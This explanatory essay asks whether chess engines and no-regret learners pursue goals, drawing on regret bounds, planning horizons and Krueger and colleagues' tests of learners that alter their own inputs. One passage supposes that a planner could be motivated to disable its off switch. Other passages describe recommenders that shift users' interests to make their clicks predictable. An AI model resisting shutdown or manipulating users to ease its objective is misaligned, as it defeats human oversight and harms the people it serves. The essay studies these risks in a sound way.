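MIRI's example of goal-oriented behaviour is Stockfish, the leading chess program. Stockfish keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does, but it changes its plans as soon as an obstacle appears. Soares likewise argues that winning however the opponent moves is the same as reliably steering the board towards checkmate.

*Chess bots do not have goals*, an online reply to MIRI, accepts that a chess bot chooses legal moves to optimise winning, or something close to it. But the bot doesn't react if the opponent makes an illegal move, and it doesn't look for more games to win. Many aims would produce the same legal moves, and few of them would look like trying to win in the wider world. The author sees no reason why training would produce one of those few, because it rewards only chess moves.

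A contributor to *The Problem* replied that chess programs are safe because their range of actions is small, not because they lack goals. People can list every output of a chess program and check that none is dangerous, which they can't do for a general system. The author answered that how narrow the training is matters more than the number of outputs. A language model trained to play chess well could produce almost any text, but the author wouldn't expect it to acquire a desire to win.

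The two sides agree about how a chess program behaves and that it is safe. They disagree about whether "goal" is the right word for an aim that exists only on the board and, more seriously, about how a system with a wider range of actions would behave. A no-regret learner also has a short list of actions, but it pursues a goal more weakly than the chess program does, even within its own game. Stockfish will give up a piece to win later, but multiplicative weights never incurs a higher loss now in order to reduce later losses.

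*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) suggests a way to make this comparison precise, by scoring how well an assumed aim predicts a player's behaviour, allowing for any level of competence. If a no-regret learner has settled on defecting against tit-for-tat, the aim "get the most from this round" predicts its moves almost perfectly. The aim "get the most from the whole game" predicts the opposite move nearly every time, because always defecting gives the lowest long-run payoff available against tit-for-tat. So if the learner has an aim, it extends over only one round. The measure would still score the learner as highly goal-directed towards its total payoff, because it treats reliably minimising something like reliably maximising it, but the paper acknowledges that this is debatable.

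### Running without a set end

The bound √(T ln N / 2) requires a learning rate chosen for a known number of rounds, T. The *doubling trick* removes this requirement. The learner plays one round, then starts afresh for two rounds, then for four, then eight, and so on, each time with the best learning rate for that period. If the game stops during the period of 2^m rounds, the total regret is at most

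√(ln N / 2) × (1 + √2 + √4 + … + √(2^m)).

Each term in the brackets is √2 times the one before, so their sum is less than √2/(√2 − 1), or about 3.4, times the last term. T is at least 2^m, because the earlier periods together lasted 2^m − 1 rounds. The regret is therefore at most about 3.4 √(T ln N / 2), whatever T turns out to be. For the customs program, this bound is about 366 over 10,000 hours, compared with 107 when the number of hours is known in advance. Gradually lowering the learning rate gives a better bound of 152, but the doubling trick works for any algorithm with a bound of this kind.

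A program that runs like this has no time limit, so it isn't a bounded task in Drexler's sense, although each of its periods is. But it still doesn't take future rounds into account, and it discards everything it has learned at each restart. If the agency announced that the customs post would close next week, the program would search exactly as before. A planner facing tit-for-tat, by contrast, would cooperate until it knew it was in the last round, then defect.

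An unlimited duration makes an aim dangerous when a system chooses today's action for its effect on all the remaining time. The customs program doesn't choose actions this way, and it uses the same means however long it runs. The agency may still want an end date, if only to make somebody check whether the program is still useful. The guarantee holds whenever somebody switches the program off.

### Foresight and reacting opponents

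Stronger guarantees against a reacting opponent can require more foresight. The table orders the guarantees by how much of the future the learner must consider.

| Guarantee | What the learner uses | How far ahead it looks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low external regret | One total per action | Not at all |
| Low swap regret | N totals per action | Not at all |
| Low policy regret, if the opponent forgets quickly | The average result of repeating an action for a block of rounds | One block |
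| Low repeated policy regret, if the opponent changes slowly | The opponent's reply to each recent history | As far as the effects of a move last |

The slowed-down Exp3 that learns to cooperate with tit-for-tat is a borderline case. It makes no predictions, but it tries moves out and chooses among them based on their later effects.

The third method of Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues is planning in the ordinary sense. It treats the last M rounds as a position in a larger game and searches for the behaviour with the lowest average loss over an unlimited future. M can be small if the opponent's memory fades quickly. For example, if γ = 1/2, the last six rounds determine the opponent's probabilities to within 1%. With two players and two actions each, that makes 4⁶ = 4,096 positions.

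A learner seems to need some foresight to profit from an opponent's reactions, but it doesn't always need foresight to protect itself. Low external regret is enough in zero-sum games, and low swap regret prevents manipulation in ordinary two-player games. None of these papers makes this comparison, but together they suggest it.

The other side is partly right. A planner takes account of its effect on later rounds, which can give it a reason to acquire resources, as in the camera example. If its model also included the off switch and the hours it would lose if it were switched off, it could have a reason to disable the switch. Soares's worry about AI systems that treat shutdown as an obstacle applies to such a planner on a small scale.

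But a learner that plans over a bounded memory for one task still doesn't have an open-ended goal. The planner in the prisoner's dilemma can only cooperate or defect, even if it looks ahead forever. To pursue a goal outside the game, it would need a wider list of actions and a model of their effects there. People therefore have to check a planner's actions and model more carefully than they would for multiplicative weights, which would ignore the later effects of disabling the off switch even if it had that option.

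### Learners that change their own inputs

A learner can also start choosing actions for their later effects without anyone intending it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict. The researchers built two small tests in which a learner can gain by changing its own future inputs and passes if it doesn't.

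In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for each is 0. However, guessing more than 0.5 for one of them removes all the randomness from the other in the next round. This adds about 0.25 to the squared error in the current round but lowers the next round's error by the other number's whole variance.

In the second test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. The learner averages 0 a round if it always cooperates and −0.5 if it always defects. The researchers set the learner to value only the current reward, so it passes if it mostly defects.

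Plain learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They didn't change the losses or rewards, but the learners often failed when the population was large, and more frequent replacement produced more failures. A learner that happened to cooperate benefited from its own earlier cooperation, scored well and got copied.

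The learners sometimes failed even when replacement happened after every round, so a longer horizon couldn't be the only cause. The researchers suspected that a correlation was also affecting training, because a learner that cooperates now has probably just cooperated and is receiving the benefit. They tested this without a population, using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, and again counted only the current reward. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly saw cooperation earn 0 and defection earn −0.5, although defecting would have earned 0.5 more in any round.

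A no-regret learner can't keep making this mistake, because each cooperative move adds 0.5 to its regret relative to always defecting. Exp3 is a no-regret algorithm that, like Q-learning, learns only from its own rewards. Krueger and colleagues didn't test it, but its regret bound allows at most about 500 cooperative moves on average in 10,000 rounds. Exp3 removes the misleading correlation by dividing each reward by the probability with which it chose the action.

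The slowed-down Exp3, however, would learn to cooperate and fail the test. A player who faces its own previous move is effectively playing against tit-for-tat, so cooperation, which counted as success in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, is a failure here. Whether people want a learner to act on its later effects depends on what it would be influencing. They may set it the task of changing a rival's behaviour, but they don't want it to change readers' interests to make them predictable.

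Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that another learner benefits from its cooperation. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of plain learners, although with ten learners and replacement after every round, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The remedy did not work well in a simulated news service. In the simulation, showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but its users' interests and the mix of users also changed more. The extra change appeared only once accuracy passed 60%. These influences were built into the simulation, so the result shows how training can exploit them but doesn't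 measure how strong they are among real readers.

Later work treats the problem as general. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, lists it as one of two main challenges that arise when a system's data change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) reports that most recommenders in use optimise only short-term engagement, and that the usual way of training language models on human feedback is similarly short-term if each response counts as a single action. Those systems resemble the plain learners that passed. But a company that ran several versions of a recommender for a month and kept the one with the most engaged users would be doing much the same as population-based training.

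Research on *performative prediction*, where a model changes the data it is meant to predict, contains a distinction much like the one between external and policy regret. A developer can repeatedly retrain a model on the data that the previous version produced, which settles at a fixed point under certain conditions, according to *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026). Or the developer can minimise *performative risk*, the expected loss on the data that the model will itself produce. In the first of Krueger's tests, retraining leaves both guesses at 0, while minimising performative risk leads to a guess just above 0.5 whenever the other number's variance exceeds 0.25.

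Outside such tests, it is harder to tell what a model has caused. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that seasons, policy changes and other people's strategies shift the data at the same time as the learner does, so the data combine its effects with theirs.
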